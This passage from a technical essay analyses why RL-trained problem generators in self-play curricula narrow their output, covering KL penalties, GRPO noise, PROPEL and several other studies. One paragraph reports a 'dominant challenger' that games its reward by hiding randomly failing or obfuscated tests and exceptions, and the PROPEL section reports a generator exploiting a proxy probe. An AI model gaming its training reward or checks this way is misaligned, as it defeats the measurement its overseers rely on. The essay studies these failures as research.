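They compare the process to a Pólya urn, from which someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The comparison explains why an early lead persists, but in the classic urn the colors settle at a random mixture and none takes over. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a closer parallel, the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which random sampling eventually eliminates all but one variant of a gene, even if no variant has an advantage. In that case, each variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so the most common variant is the most likely to take over, but a rarer one can.

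Groups with identical rewards add no noise of this kind under RLOO and GRPO, because they produce no update. But a generator's rewards are rarely identical even for equally good puzzles, because they depend on a handful of attempts by the solver. For example, if four puzzles all have a true pass rate of one half and the solver happens to get them right 4, 4, 3 and 2 times out of eight, the variance reward gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.19. GRPO turns these into scores of 0.76, 0.76, 0.15 and −1.68. The update then makes the last puzzle much less likely only because of chance, and probably makes its topic less likely too. This is a source of drift that a model rewarded for perfectly checked answers does not have.

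### What a KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues' equation holds only "as long as the objective remains expected return". Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the equation, so the equation doesn't support their claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of either term. Later in the paper, they say more carefully that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

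The new optimum is easy to derive. With a penalty of strength β, outcome *i* earns

rᵢ − β log(πᵢ/π₀ᵢ)

where π₀ᵢ is its probability under the reference model. At the optimum, this quantity has to be the same for every outcome. If one outcome earned more than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the total. (The move also changes the logarithms, but to first order those changes cancel.) Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for πᵢ gives

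πᵢ = π₀ᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a long-established result. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that training with the penalty is the same as fitting the model to this distribution. Sinha and colleagues' multiplier still affects how fast each logit moves, but it no longer determines where exact gradient flow ends. As an outcome becomes more common its deduction grows, and the push on it reaches zero before it has taken everything.

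*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every outcome the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. These probabilities do stay above zero, but they can be far too small to matter. The table shows the optimum when the reference model produces each of the five levels 20% of the time.

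| Penalty strength β | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 | Expected reward | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.144 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 18.1% | 20.8% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 18.1% | 0.151 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 22.9% | 42.8% | 22.9% | 5.7% | 0.198 | 1.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.004% | 4.0% | 91.9% | 4.0% | 0.004% | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

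At β = 0.1 the generator still writes a fair number of very easy and very hard puzzles. At β = 0.02 it writes one of the hardest puzzles only about once in 27,000 tries. Because the reference model is uniform, an entropy bonus over the five levels would give the same figures, with its strength λ in place of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues explain the sharp drop by looking at the ratio between two outcomes:

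log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = log(π₀ᵢ/π₀ⱼ) + (rᵢ − rⱼ)/β

The ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one outcome about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that is equally likely under the reference model. Better exploration or longer training would not fix this, because the concentrated distribution is the objective's optimum.

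Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of outputs that use the same reasoning strategy. For any concentration below 100%, the optimum is at least that concentrated once the ratio of the reward gap to β is large enough. In the five-level example, the middle level makes up more than 99% of the output once β falls below about 0.012.

### The size of the reward and the form of the penalty

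Only the ratio of reward to β matters in these formulas, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Rewards that peak in the same place can still narrow the output by very different amounts. R-Zero's tent-shaped reward, min(s, 1 − s), falls more steeply from its peak than the variance reward. If the measured rate equals the true one, the optimum at β = 0.1 puts 84% of puzzles at the middle level with R-Zero's reward, 43% with the variance reward, and 98.6% with the doubled version of R-Zero's reward in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*. A team that copied another team's β but wrote the reward in a different form could get a much narrower generator.

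GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this dependence on scale, but it can also make the KL penalty much weaker than it looks. In a group with seven middle-level puzzles and one from an adjacent level, the odd one's reward is 0.055 below the group's average, and the division turns this into a score of −2.65. The original GRPO applies the KL penalty outside the division, so in this group the reward term becomes 48 times stronger while β stays the same. As the generator narrows, more groups look like this one.

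The direction of the penalty matters as well. The usual version, the reverse KL, averages the log-ratio over the generator's own outputs. The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it penalizes the generator heavily for dropping anything that the reference model writes often. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward version by accident. They show that its optimum is

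πᵢ = βπ₀ᵢ / (Λ − rᵢ)

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the five-level example with β = 0.02, this leaves 84% of puzzles at the middle level and 1.9% at each extreme, about 500 times as many extreme puzzles as the reverse KL leaves. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction if the aim is to cover several high-reward outcomes. For low-reward cases at the edges of the difficulty range, the direction seems to matter a great deal.

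### Equal rewards and the reference model

If two outcomes earn the same reward, the reward term in the ratio formula is zero, and they keep their ratio from the reference model however weak or strong the penalty is. A generator that started with nine shopping puzzles for every geometry puzzle would still have nine to one at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by rescaling the reward, and Sinha and colleagues by dividing it by the outcome's frequency. An entropy bonus also reduces the imbalance somewhat. When β and λ are equal, GX-Chen and colleagues' more general formula takes the square root of the reference ratio, which reduces nine to one to three to one.

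When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which has more influence on the output. Suppose the reference model writes very easy puzzles (p = 0.95) twenty times as often as medium ones (p = 0.5). The two are equally common at the optimum when β = (0.25 − 0.0475)/log 20 ≈ 0.068. With a larger β, easy puzzles remain more common, and with a smaller one, medium puzzles become more common. A single β can't be expected to keep a good mixture when the reference model is this unbalanced.

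GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt that asked for a random choice between 1 and 2. Either answer earned a full point if it was correctly formatted. They used KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which was the more likely answer at the start.

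GX-Chen and colleagues' theory of the optimum predicts that the original preference for 1 will persist, but not that it will become total, let alone that a few runs will settle on 2. Sampling noise and the probability multiplier can explain both results. So although they present this experiment alongside their account of a badly chosen objective, it is also good evidence that training can narrow the output well beyond what the objective requires. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) draw the same distinction in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They attribute the extra narrowing in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimization process, because the ideal optimum preserves the ratios between equally correct outputs.

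A KL penalty seems to prevent this extra narrowing in some settings but not others. In a simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty strength they tried. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems, and their runs eventually collapsed with or without a KL penalty. They identified collapse by a sudden fall in accuracy, which could have other causes, but their separate analysis of the models' strategies also found that distinct strategies had disappeared.

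These experiments all used rewards that stayed fixed during training. A generator's reward changes as the solver improves, which makes losing levels more harmful. Suppose the hardest of the five levels becomes medium difficulty for the solver after some months of training. At β = 0.02, the new optimum would put about 92% of the output at that level. But the generator has to write such a puzzle before it can be rewarded for it. If only one in 27,000 of its puzzles is at that level, a run with 128 puzzles per step would produce one about every 210 steps.

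## What narrows in practice: difficulty, topic or skill?

These rewards directly favor a narrow range of difficulty, and narrowing in topic is a side effect of training. A generator can also narrow in skill while still covering many topics, because problems on different topics can require the same skill. In the experiments so far, generators have often narrowed sharply in topic but less in difficulty than the theory predicts, and some ended up writing mostly problems outside the rewarded range.

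Many papers report only narrowing in topic or wording. *OpenSIR* (2025), for example, compares generated problems by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), word sequences and shared concepts. Without a diversity reward, the problems cluster in a few regions. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the loss of task diversity as a failure and treats the right level of difficulty as a separate goal. This is reasonable for teams that want medium-difficulty training problems, but the easy and hard problems that disappear go uncounted.

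### PROPEL

Wolf and colleagues, who introduced PROPEL in June 2026, give figures for both difficulty and topic, which is unusual. PROPEL targets tasks that the solver completes in one to three of eight attempts. Measuring this during training is slow because a single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes, so PROPEL replaces the solver with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a task falls within that range.

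The untrained generator first writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one eight times. The probe learns to predict the results from the activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes each task. During reinforcement learning, a valid task receives the probe's raw score and an invalid one receives −0.2. The solver is not used again until after training, when it attempts new tasks from the trained generator, so the final results don't rely on the probe's predictions. The probe is not very accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 65% for code puzzles with the smaller solver, compared with 50% for guessing.

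In a code puzzle, the generator writes a Python function, ten inputs and a hint. The solver sees the hint and the results for five inputs, and has to reproduce the function's behavior on the other five.

| Tasks and solver size | In the band, before and after | Most common topic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 3 billion parameters | 10.1% → 20.0% | 31.8% → 73.5% |
| Code, 7 billion | 5.3% → 12.6% | 29.3% → 67.4% |
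| Mathematics, 3 billion | 24.7% → 41.9% | 60.5% → 75.1% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 16.6% → 27.9% | 60.5% → 51.6% |
| Software bugs, 27 billion | 9.8% → 19.6% | 60.5% → 71.8% |

(The band shares for mathematics cover only problems on which two larger models agreed about the answer. The software row is for code repositories that the generator had not seen in training, with an attempt limit of three and a band of one or two successes. Its "topic" is the file that the generator edited most often.)

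In the first row, difficulty narrowed much less than topic. The share of tasks in the band doubled, but four fifths of the trained generator's tasks were still outside it, while the most common topic, sorting and ordering, went from 32% to 74% of the output. Some of the increase in the band came from writing fewer broken tasks, since the valid share rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks alone, the share in the band rose from 15% to 22%, mostly because the share of easy tasks, which the solver got right all eight times, fell.

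The mathematics rows suggest that a difficulty target does not necessarily narrow the range of topics. Both runs started from the same generator and prompt, but the probe was trained to predict a different solver in each. The most common topic's share rose in one run and fell in the other.

It is also unclear how much of the 74% comes from the difficulty target and how much from the probe. Wolf and colleagues describe the concentration as a failure of the proxy, in which the generator finds a family of tasks that the probe scores highly, whether or not they belong in the band. They also ran a version with the real solver in the reward, which reached 14.0% in the band, but they do not report its topic share. That figure would have been the best test of whether a pass-rate reward alone produces the same concentration.

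Their experiments with a second probe support the proxy explanation. In the main two-probe variant, a task earns the lower of the two scores, so it has to satisfy both. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, this cut the most common topic's share from 67% to 54%, and the share of tasks in the band fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. With the smaller solver, the topic's share fell only from 74% to 69%, well within the variation between runs.

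A different second probe did better. Wolf and colleagues trained it to reject tasks that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful, and again gave each task the lower of the two scores. In a single run, the most common topic made up 32% of tasks, the same as before training, and 15.3% of tasks were in the band, which preserves about half of the original gain. The band therefore evidently allows far more variety than the first generator produced.

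They also varied the strength of the KL penalty, β. A weaker penalty put more tasks in the band but concentrated them on fewer topics. They settled on β = 0.05 for code and 0.1 for mathematics, and at 0.02 the mathematics run collapsed completely. This is unsurprising given the exponential formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. Before training, the probe's rewards for mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 0.18 with the larger solver. If two problems start out equally likely and their rewards differ by that amount, the optimum makes the higher-reward problem about six times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and almost 9,000 times as likely at β = 0.02.

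### Problems in the band that teach little

A task can fall within the band without requiring much skill. One of the two in-band puzzles that Wolf and colleagues print sorts a list, builds up running totals and returns the last one, which is the sum of the list whether or not it is sorted. The hint describes every step, yet the solver succeeded in only two of eight attempts. The other puzzle also sorts a list, splits it in two and adds up the parts. These are the shortest valid examples with their scores, so they may not be typical, but they show how a generator can make an easy function hard for a small model by adding steps that don't affect the result.

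*CasePlay* (2026) measured this problem in medicine by testing SPICE, an earlier system that writes questions from documents and rewards intermediate difficulty, on clinical case reports. The questions kept returning to the same prominent clues, and together they never covered more than 33% of the source material. There is no figure for an untrained generator, so the narrow coverage may have been present before training. Of the questions that the solver got right exactly half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less on a quality rubric. Training on a random sample of these questions raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on an equally large sample of the higher-quality ones raised it to 64.3%. Both gains are small, but the difficulty reward would not have distinguished the two samples, because all of these questions would have earned the maximum.

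Measures of variety can also miss repeated skills. Li and colleagues point out that most self-play systems penalize only surface similarity within the current batch.

### The tunnel-vision argument

In an appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper, Wei and colleagues argue that a generator could keep a solver at the target pass rate forever while varying only one thing. They call this generator the tunnel-vision challenger. Suppose the solver finds long multiplication hard. The generator lengthens the numbers until the solver succeeds at the target rate, then lengthens them again when the solver improves. The solver presumably never learns to multiply numbers of unlimited length, so the generator can keep earning the highest expected reward without ever writing a problem about anything else.

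Multiplication is only one possible way to adjust difficulty. A generator of software bugs could hide the same type of bug under heavier obfuscation. It could also chain several tasks and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each task right 90% of the time, and the results are independent, a chain of 13 has a pass rate of 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25. If the solver improves to 97% per task, a chain of 45 brings the pass rate back to 0.25, so a chart of pass rates would show the generator on target in both cases.

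This works only if difficulty can keep rising along the knob. If the solver can run Python, for instance, longer multiplications are no harder for it, and the generator needs a different knob. The generator also has to learn how the knob affects the pass rate and adjust it as the solver changes. Wei and colleagues' solver did almost as well when they left the pass rate out of the generator's reward, which is some reason to doubt that generators learn this easily. The solver will stop learning anything useful only if practice along the knob also doesn't carry over to other problems.

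Even if all of this holds, the argument shows only that tunnel vision is one of the best strategies, because a generator that mixed multiplication, geometry and logic at the same pass rate would receive the same reward. Something else has to favor the narrow strategy, such as the extra updates that common outputs receive or random drift between equally rewarded topics. It may also be easier to learn one way of adjusting difficulty than several. If the reward includes a bonus for variety, the mixed generator scores higher and tunnel vision is no longer optimal.

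PROPEL's result fits part of the argument because it shows that training toward a difficulty band can concentrate a generator on one family of tasks. But PROPEL's solver was frozen, so the generator never had to adapt to an improving solver, and 80% of tasks fell outside the band, so the generator was not holding any target pass rate. Wolf and colleagues also did not identify a knob within the sorting tasks. The run with the corrective second probe suggests that much of the concentration came from the first probe's mistakes, which are not part of Wei and colleagues' argument. I count PROPEL as evidence for concentration in general, but as very weak evidence for tunnel vision.

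*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case. Its solver proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, and keeps learning throughout the run. For each of 3,323 target theorems that the solver has not yet proved, a generator writes a related but easier one. The generator's reward combines the solver's pass rate with a relevance and clarity score from a third model, the Guide.

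When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and left only the pass rate, the generator eventually produced many more problems that the solver could learn from. But over 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. It looks very much as if the generator was adjusting difficulty simply by adding alternatives. The subject matter still varied to some extent because each prompt contained a different target theorem, so this generator narrowed mainly in the form of its problems.

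Removing the Guide harmed the solver only slightly. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets without the Guide and 67.1% with it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The result was much worse in a second experiment, where they also removed the target theorems from the prompts, leaving the generator with a fixed prompt and a pure pass-rate reward. The generator still wrote plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than when it trained on the targets alone. This fits Wei and colleagues' advice to base generated problems on large and varied real data and to keep the generator close to its original instructions.

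A reward for something other than difficulty can also narrow the output. *CompassPlay* used the same theorems, but its generator started from theorems the solver had already proved. With its reward for useful training effects, 96% of eligible problems were near-copies of the starting theorem by iteration 75. With a plain difficulty reward, near-copies fell below 1%.

The generator that hides a randomly passing test is an example of what Wei and colleagues call a dominant challenger, which can set the pass rate whatever the solver does. They describe a way around each obvious rule against such a test. If tests must give the same result every time, the generator can compute a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. If the original program must pass, it can add an exception for that exact program. If it can't tamper with the tests, it can put the random failure in the program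 itself and scramble the code so that the solver can't find it.

This strategy requires far more freedom than tunnel vision, which even a generator that writes only arithmetic can use. Wei and colleagues doubt that a generator would discover it without knowing how its own training works. They also concede in a footnote that the strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could deliberately do worse, though it has no reason to.

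### When the output ends up outside the band

Both arguments assume that the generator can hit its target, which PROPEL's software generator mostly failed to do. On unfamiliar repositories, training cut the share of trivial bugs from 72% to 20%, but raised the share that were too hard from 18% to 61%. The share in the band rose from 10% to 20%. The entropy over these three levels rose from 1.11 to 1.36 bits, so the spread of difficulty increased. The generator may have shifted toward bugs that were too hard because most of the out-of-band bugs in the probe's training data were trivial. A probe could do fairly well on such data by learning to recognize trivial bugs, and would then give high scores to bugs that were too hard.

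The opposite happened when Wolf and colleagues used their corrective probe without the original one. The generator moved to very easy string puzzles, and the solver got 89% of the generator's output right on all eight attempts. Only 1.8% was in the band.

Using the actual pass rate in the reward doesn't guarantee that questions land in the target band either. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran R-Zero with a band from 0.3 to 0.7. Between the first and second rounds, the average value for the generated questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter one. They call this value difficulty but compare it with an upper limit on solver accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the questions became too hard or too easy, but both averages ended well outside the band.

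A 2026 Stanford course project, Allen and Stäblein's *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, produced both kinds of miss in one system. It used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver has to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, given 26, 4 and 2, the solver can reach 44 with (26 − 4) × 2. The generator and solver were copies of a model with half a billion parameters, and a brute-force program removed unsolvable puzzles.

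In one setting, the generator was trained with a large learning rate (10⁻⁵) and a weak KL penalty (0.001), and was rewarded only for puzzles with a pass rate between 0.05 and 0.75. The puzzles became easier until the solver solved nearly all of them, and the generator's reward fell to zero. The reward could then no longer correct the problem, because a puzzle with a pass rate of 0.8 received the same reward as one with a pass rate of 1, so RLOO had no differences to learn from. The KL penalty was also too weak to pull the generator back. A large learning rate makes it easier to overshoot a reward band like this before any correction can happen.

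In the other setting, the learning rate was ten times smaller and the KL penalty twenty times stronger. The reward was tent-shaped, peaking at a pass rate of 0.4, and half of the solver's puzzles came from a fixed set. This time the puzzles were too hard, with an average pass rate of 0.17 even on the steps that produced usable puzzles.

Small steps and a strong anchor keep a generator close to the original model, which is a problem if that model writes bad puzzles. The original model here probably did. In a separate test, even after Allen and Stäblein trained it on about 400,000 example puzzles, only about 20% of the puzzles it wrote had a solution.

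But missing rewards seem to have mattered more than the anchor. The training code needed puzzles in multiples of eight, so it rounded down the number of solvable ones. If seven of the 16 puzzles in a step had solutions, the code discarded all seven. As a result, the generator received no reward on 71% of steps. Allen and Stäblein fixed this by filling the gaps with puzzles from the fixed set. They kept the same learning rate, KL penalty and reward, and the pass rate rose to around the 0.4 target, so the anchor alone had not been holding it back. The too-easy result is harder to attribute to one cause, because that setting also differed in its reward and its use of fixed puzzles.

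The results show no sign that hitting the target difficulty improved the solver. Its single-attempt accuracy was 51.5% before the fix and 45.5% after it, while ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed puzzles reached 54.7%. These differences could easily be noise, since each setting was run once and the test set had 50 puzzles.

A generator can also stop receiving rewards without a bug. When Bailey and colleagues trained their theorem prover with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does, the prover's answers became nearly deterministic. It then proved most problems either every time or never, and the generator got no reward for either kind. With a simpler method that trained only on correct proofs of harder problems, the prover's answers stayed varied, the pass rates spread out again, and the generator could learn.

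## How does the spread change as training goes on?

A generator's output usually starts broad and narrows during training. At first, the spread comes from the reference model and the random choice of tokens, because the reward has hardly changed any probabilities. As the reward takes effect, the very easy and very hard cases disappear first. But if the solver is also learning, the difficulty that the reward favors rises in absolute terms, so a whole run can cover a wider range than any single checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator from one moment in training).

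### Training time and the KL penalty

An idealized update makes the timing easy to calculate. At each step, it multiplies the probability of outcome *i* by exp(ηrᵢ), where η is the step size and rᵢ the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After *n* steps the total training time is T = nη, and

πᵢ(T) = π₀ᵢ exp(T rᵢ) / Z

This is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with T in place of 1/β. Stopping an unpenalized run at T = 10 therefore gives the same generator as training to the end with a penalty of β = 0.1. The table tracks the five-level example, in which the reference model writes each level 20% of the time.

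| Training time T | Equivalent β | Each extreme | Each neighbor of the middle | Middle level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11.4% | 22.9% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.7% | 22.9% | 42.8% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 17.8% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.004% | 4.0% | 91.9% |

The odds of the middle level over an extreme one double every (log 2)/0.2025 = 3.4 units of time, while its odds over a neighboring level double only every (log 2)/0.0625 = 11.1 units. The neighboring levels gain share at first because their reward is above average until most of the extreme puzzles are gone. They fall back to their original 20% at about T = 16.5, when each extreme level is down to 2%.

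These times depend on the size of the reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its reward as 1 − 2|s − ½|. With that reward, the gap between the middle and the extremes is 0.9, so the odds would double every 0.8 units. There is no simple way to convert T into the training steps of a real language model.

If the reference model is unbalanced, the spread can increase before it shrinks. Suppose there are only two levels, and very easy puzzles are twenty times as common as medium ones at the start. The two are equally common at T = 14.8, when the entropy peaks at 1 bit, and by T = 29.6 medium puzzles are twenty times as common as very easy ones. A rise in spread partway through a run, such as the one Wolf and colleagues measured for software bugs, is therefore not evidence that the spread will last.

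A penalty or entropy bonus stops the narrowing at a fixed point. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves that with an entropy bonus of strength τ, the distance to the final distribution is multiplied by 1 − τη at every step. A KL penalty works the same way in this model. At β = 0.1, a run of length 10 narrows the distribution as much as an unpenalized run of length 6.3, and no run, however long, narrows it more than an unpenalized run of length 10. In a simulation with five options and a uniform reference in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the learned policy stayed near the reference under a strong penalty and approached the single best option under a weak one.

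Some teams periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which removes the fixed point. If each round runs to completion, five rounds at β = 0.1 end where a single round at β = 0.02 would. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends such resets because they let a model reach the highest reward in small, safe steps. That is a good reason to use them when training a solver, but a designer who added the penalty to keep extreme cases would lose that benefit.

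### How real updates differ

The extremes vanish more slowly under the ordinary policy gradient than under the idealized update, because the ordinary gradient multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability. The generator therefore gets few updates against puzzles it rarely writes. By my calculation, exact gradient flow on the five-level example leaves each extreme at about 7% at T = 50, compared with 0.004% under the idealized update. When the middle level reaches 92%, each extreme still makes up nearly 1%. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a related bound, in which the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an exponential rate for the natural policy gradient, which corresponds to the idealized update here.

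The ordinary gradient can also make the best outcome rare for a while. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the untrained model gives a best response at least one time in six. During training, the expected reward rises steadily, but the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small before it recovers. They use exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the drop. A KL penalty to the original model doesn't prevent it either, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to end up near the optimum, and a weak penalty counteracts the drop only after most of it has happened. A generator checkpoint from the middle of a run could therefore be concentrated on a difficulty level that isn't the best-rewarded one.

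### A generator that collapsed onto one setting

Another Stanford student project with Countdown puzzles tracked both the generator's entropy and the solver's accuracy. The solver was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the generator was a network with about 70,000. The generator chose only how many numbers a puzzle had, how large they were, and how large the target was. A program then wrote puzzles to match and discarded any without a solution. The solver made 16 attempts at each puzzle, and the generator's reward was p(1 − p) plus an entropy bonus of strength 0.01.

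The generator's entropy fell to zero and stayed there for the last third of the run, when all the puzzles came from one hard setting. The solver's accuracy on 50 test puzzles with three or four numbers fell from 48.9% at step 25 to 47.6% at step 44 and 40.5% at step 100.

A reward based on the pass rate can favor a setting that is hard in absolute terms. If the solver gets 90% of puzzles with three small numbers right and 50% of those with four large numbers, the easier setting earns 0.09 and the harder one 0.25. Even at a pass rate of 20%, the harder setting would still earn more, at 0.16. The project gives no pass rate for the setting the generator ended on, so that rate could have been well below one half.

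The student then tried stronger entropy bonuses and a mixture with an existing, curated set of puzzles.

| Source of the solver's puzzles | Entropy bonus | Accuracy on 3–4 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Curated set only | – | 59.0% |
| Settings chosen uniformly at random | – | 49.4% |
| Hand-written schedule, easy to hard | – | 44.1% |
| Trained generator | 0.01 | 40.5% |
| Trained generator | 0.1 | 50.5% |
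| Trained generator | 0.3 | 51.4% |
| Trained generator and 50% curated | 0.1 | 57.8% |
| Trained generator and 50% curated | 0.3 | 58.3% |

The formula for the optimum shows why a bonus of 0.01 was too weak. With the variance reward, that bonus would make the middle level of the five-level example about 500 times as likely as a neighboring one, while a bonus of 0.1 would make it less than twice as likely. All four runs with stronger bonuses avoided the collapse. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) similarly found that PAIRED, which learns to generate game levels as training environments, needed a well-tuned entropy bonus to perform well.

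I think the student's explanation, that the solver overfitted to a narrow band of puzzles, is probably right but accounts for only about half of the gap. Uniformly chosen settings can't collapse, yet they still left the solver almost ten points behind the curated set, and the trained generator with the weak bonus left it another nine points behind. With a stronger bonus, the trained generator did about as well as uniform choice, so there is no clear sign that training it helped. Nobody ran the weak bonus together with curated puzzles, so the collapse might matter less when half the training material comes from elsewhere.

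These experiments are also small and noisy. With 50 test puzzles, the standard error of each accuracy could be as high as seven percentage points, although every method was tested on the same puzzles. Some runs stopped early, with the hand-written schedule stopping as early as step 56. A second test set, with five or six numbers, was uninformative because it was too hard for every method.

### Randomness and difficulty in Absolute Zero

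Chae and colleagues measured entropy per token during the training of Absolute Zero, in which one language model both generates and solves problems. Entropy fell at both model sizes they trained, and at both it stayed higher when the model was generating problems than when it was solving them.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version without updates from the generator's reward. Its entropy stayed higher than the normal version's. They attribute this to normal training applying two sets of updates to the same model. They call this generator frozen, but it shares its parameters with the solver, so it presumably still changed as the solver learned. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the difficulty reward itself lowers entropy or whether more updates of any kind would.

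One test of how difficulty changed used 800 questions sampled from different points in training, each asking for the output of a program. The trained 7-billion-parameter model and the original model from before this training each attempted every question eight times. Questions from later in training had lower pass rates. Since neither model changed during the test, the questions themselves must have become harder.

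So randomness fell while difficulty rose, but neither token entropy nor an average pass rate shows how widely the problems were spread over difficulty.

### Narrowing after the reward has peaked

Diversity can keep falling even when there is no more reward to gain. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. They counted how many different correct paths it produced in 100 attempts at the same pair of start and destination. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of different paths kept falling until only one was left for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as training continued.

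They prove that once the model has stopped making wrong moves, its distribution over the correct ones is expected to move away from uniform or, at best, stay where it is. Under the idealized update, the distribution would not change, because all the correct moves receive the same reward. With sampling, it drifts because their reward has no baseline, so every correct path the model happens to produce becomes more likely. RLOO and GRPO would stop this drift, but not the drift caused by chance differences in a generator's rewards.

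In the same experiment, a KL penalty kept the number of paths high but lowered training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Wang and colleagues argue that whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the original model, since the penalty preserves both its good and bad behavior.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tradeoff in language models trained on mathematics. Two GRPO-type methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. In a separate test with GRPO, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.04 delayed the collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy. Collapse here means a fall in accuracy, often with sharp jumps in entropy, so it isn't the same as narrowing. Both experiments also trained models to solve problems. A generator may not face the same tradeoff, because a designer who wants a wide range of cases may want it to miss the reward's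 peak more often.

### The favored band moves

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in the generator and solver separately by pairing versions of each from different points in the same run. The pass rate of the solver from step 200 fell from 55% to 35% when it was given questions from later generators, up to step 640. When later solvers were given questions from the step-200 generator, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%, so questions that were of medium difficulty at step 200 had become easy by the end.

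*π-Play* (2026) reports the same trend for questions that require web-style searches. A fixed solver from step 50 scored 57.1 on 2,000 questions from the generator at step 50, and 45.1 on questions from step 150.

Huang, Yu and colleagues give a fuller grid for R-Zero, using 200 questions from each of three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Questions from | Solver at step 15 | Solver at step 30 | Solver at step 45 | R-Zero's own labels correct |
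|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 15 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79% |
| Step 30 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Step 45 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

The shift is much smaller here. The final solver's average pass rate differs by only about ten points between the first round's questions and the last round's, and each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points because it is based on 200 questions. The untrained model even did better on the second set (52.5%) than on the first (48.0%).

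If the band of rewarded difficulty moves during training, the pooled output of a run can be much more varied than the output of any single checkpoint. Suppose a generator writes only one-operation puzzles at the first checkpoint, only two-operation puzzles at the second, and so on up to five. Each checkpoint has zero entropy over the number of operations, but an equal mixture of all five has the maximum of 2.32 bits. A chart of the latest output would show complete collapse, even though the solver's training material had covered all five levels over the run.

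Pooling puzzles from across training restores easy cases better than hard ones. Most of the pooled puzzles are easy or medium for the final solver, since the generator made them for weaker solvers. The pool has no puzzles that are still too hard for the final solver, unless the generator missed its target. It also lacks puzzles that were already too easy at the start.

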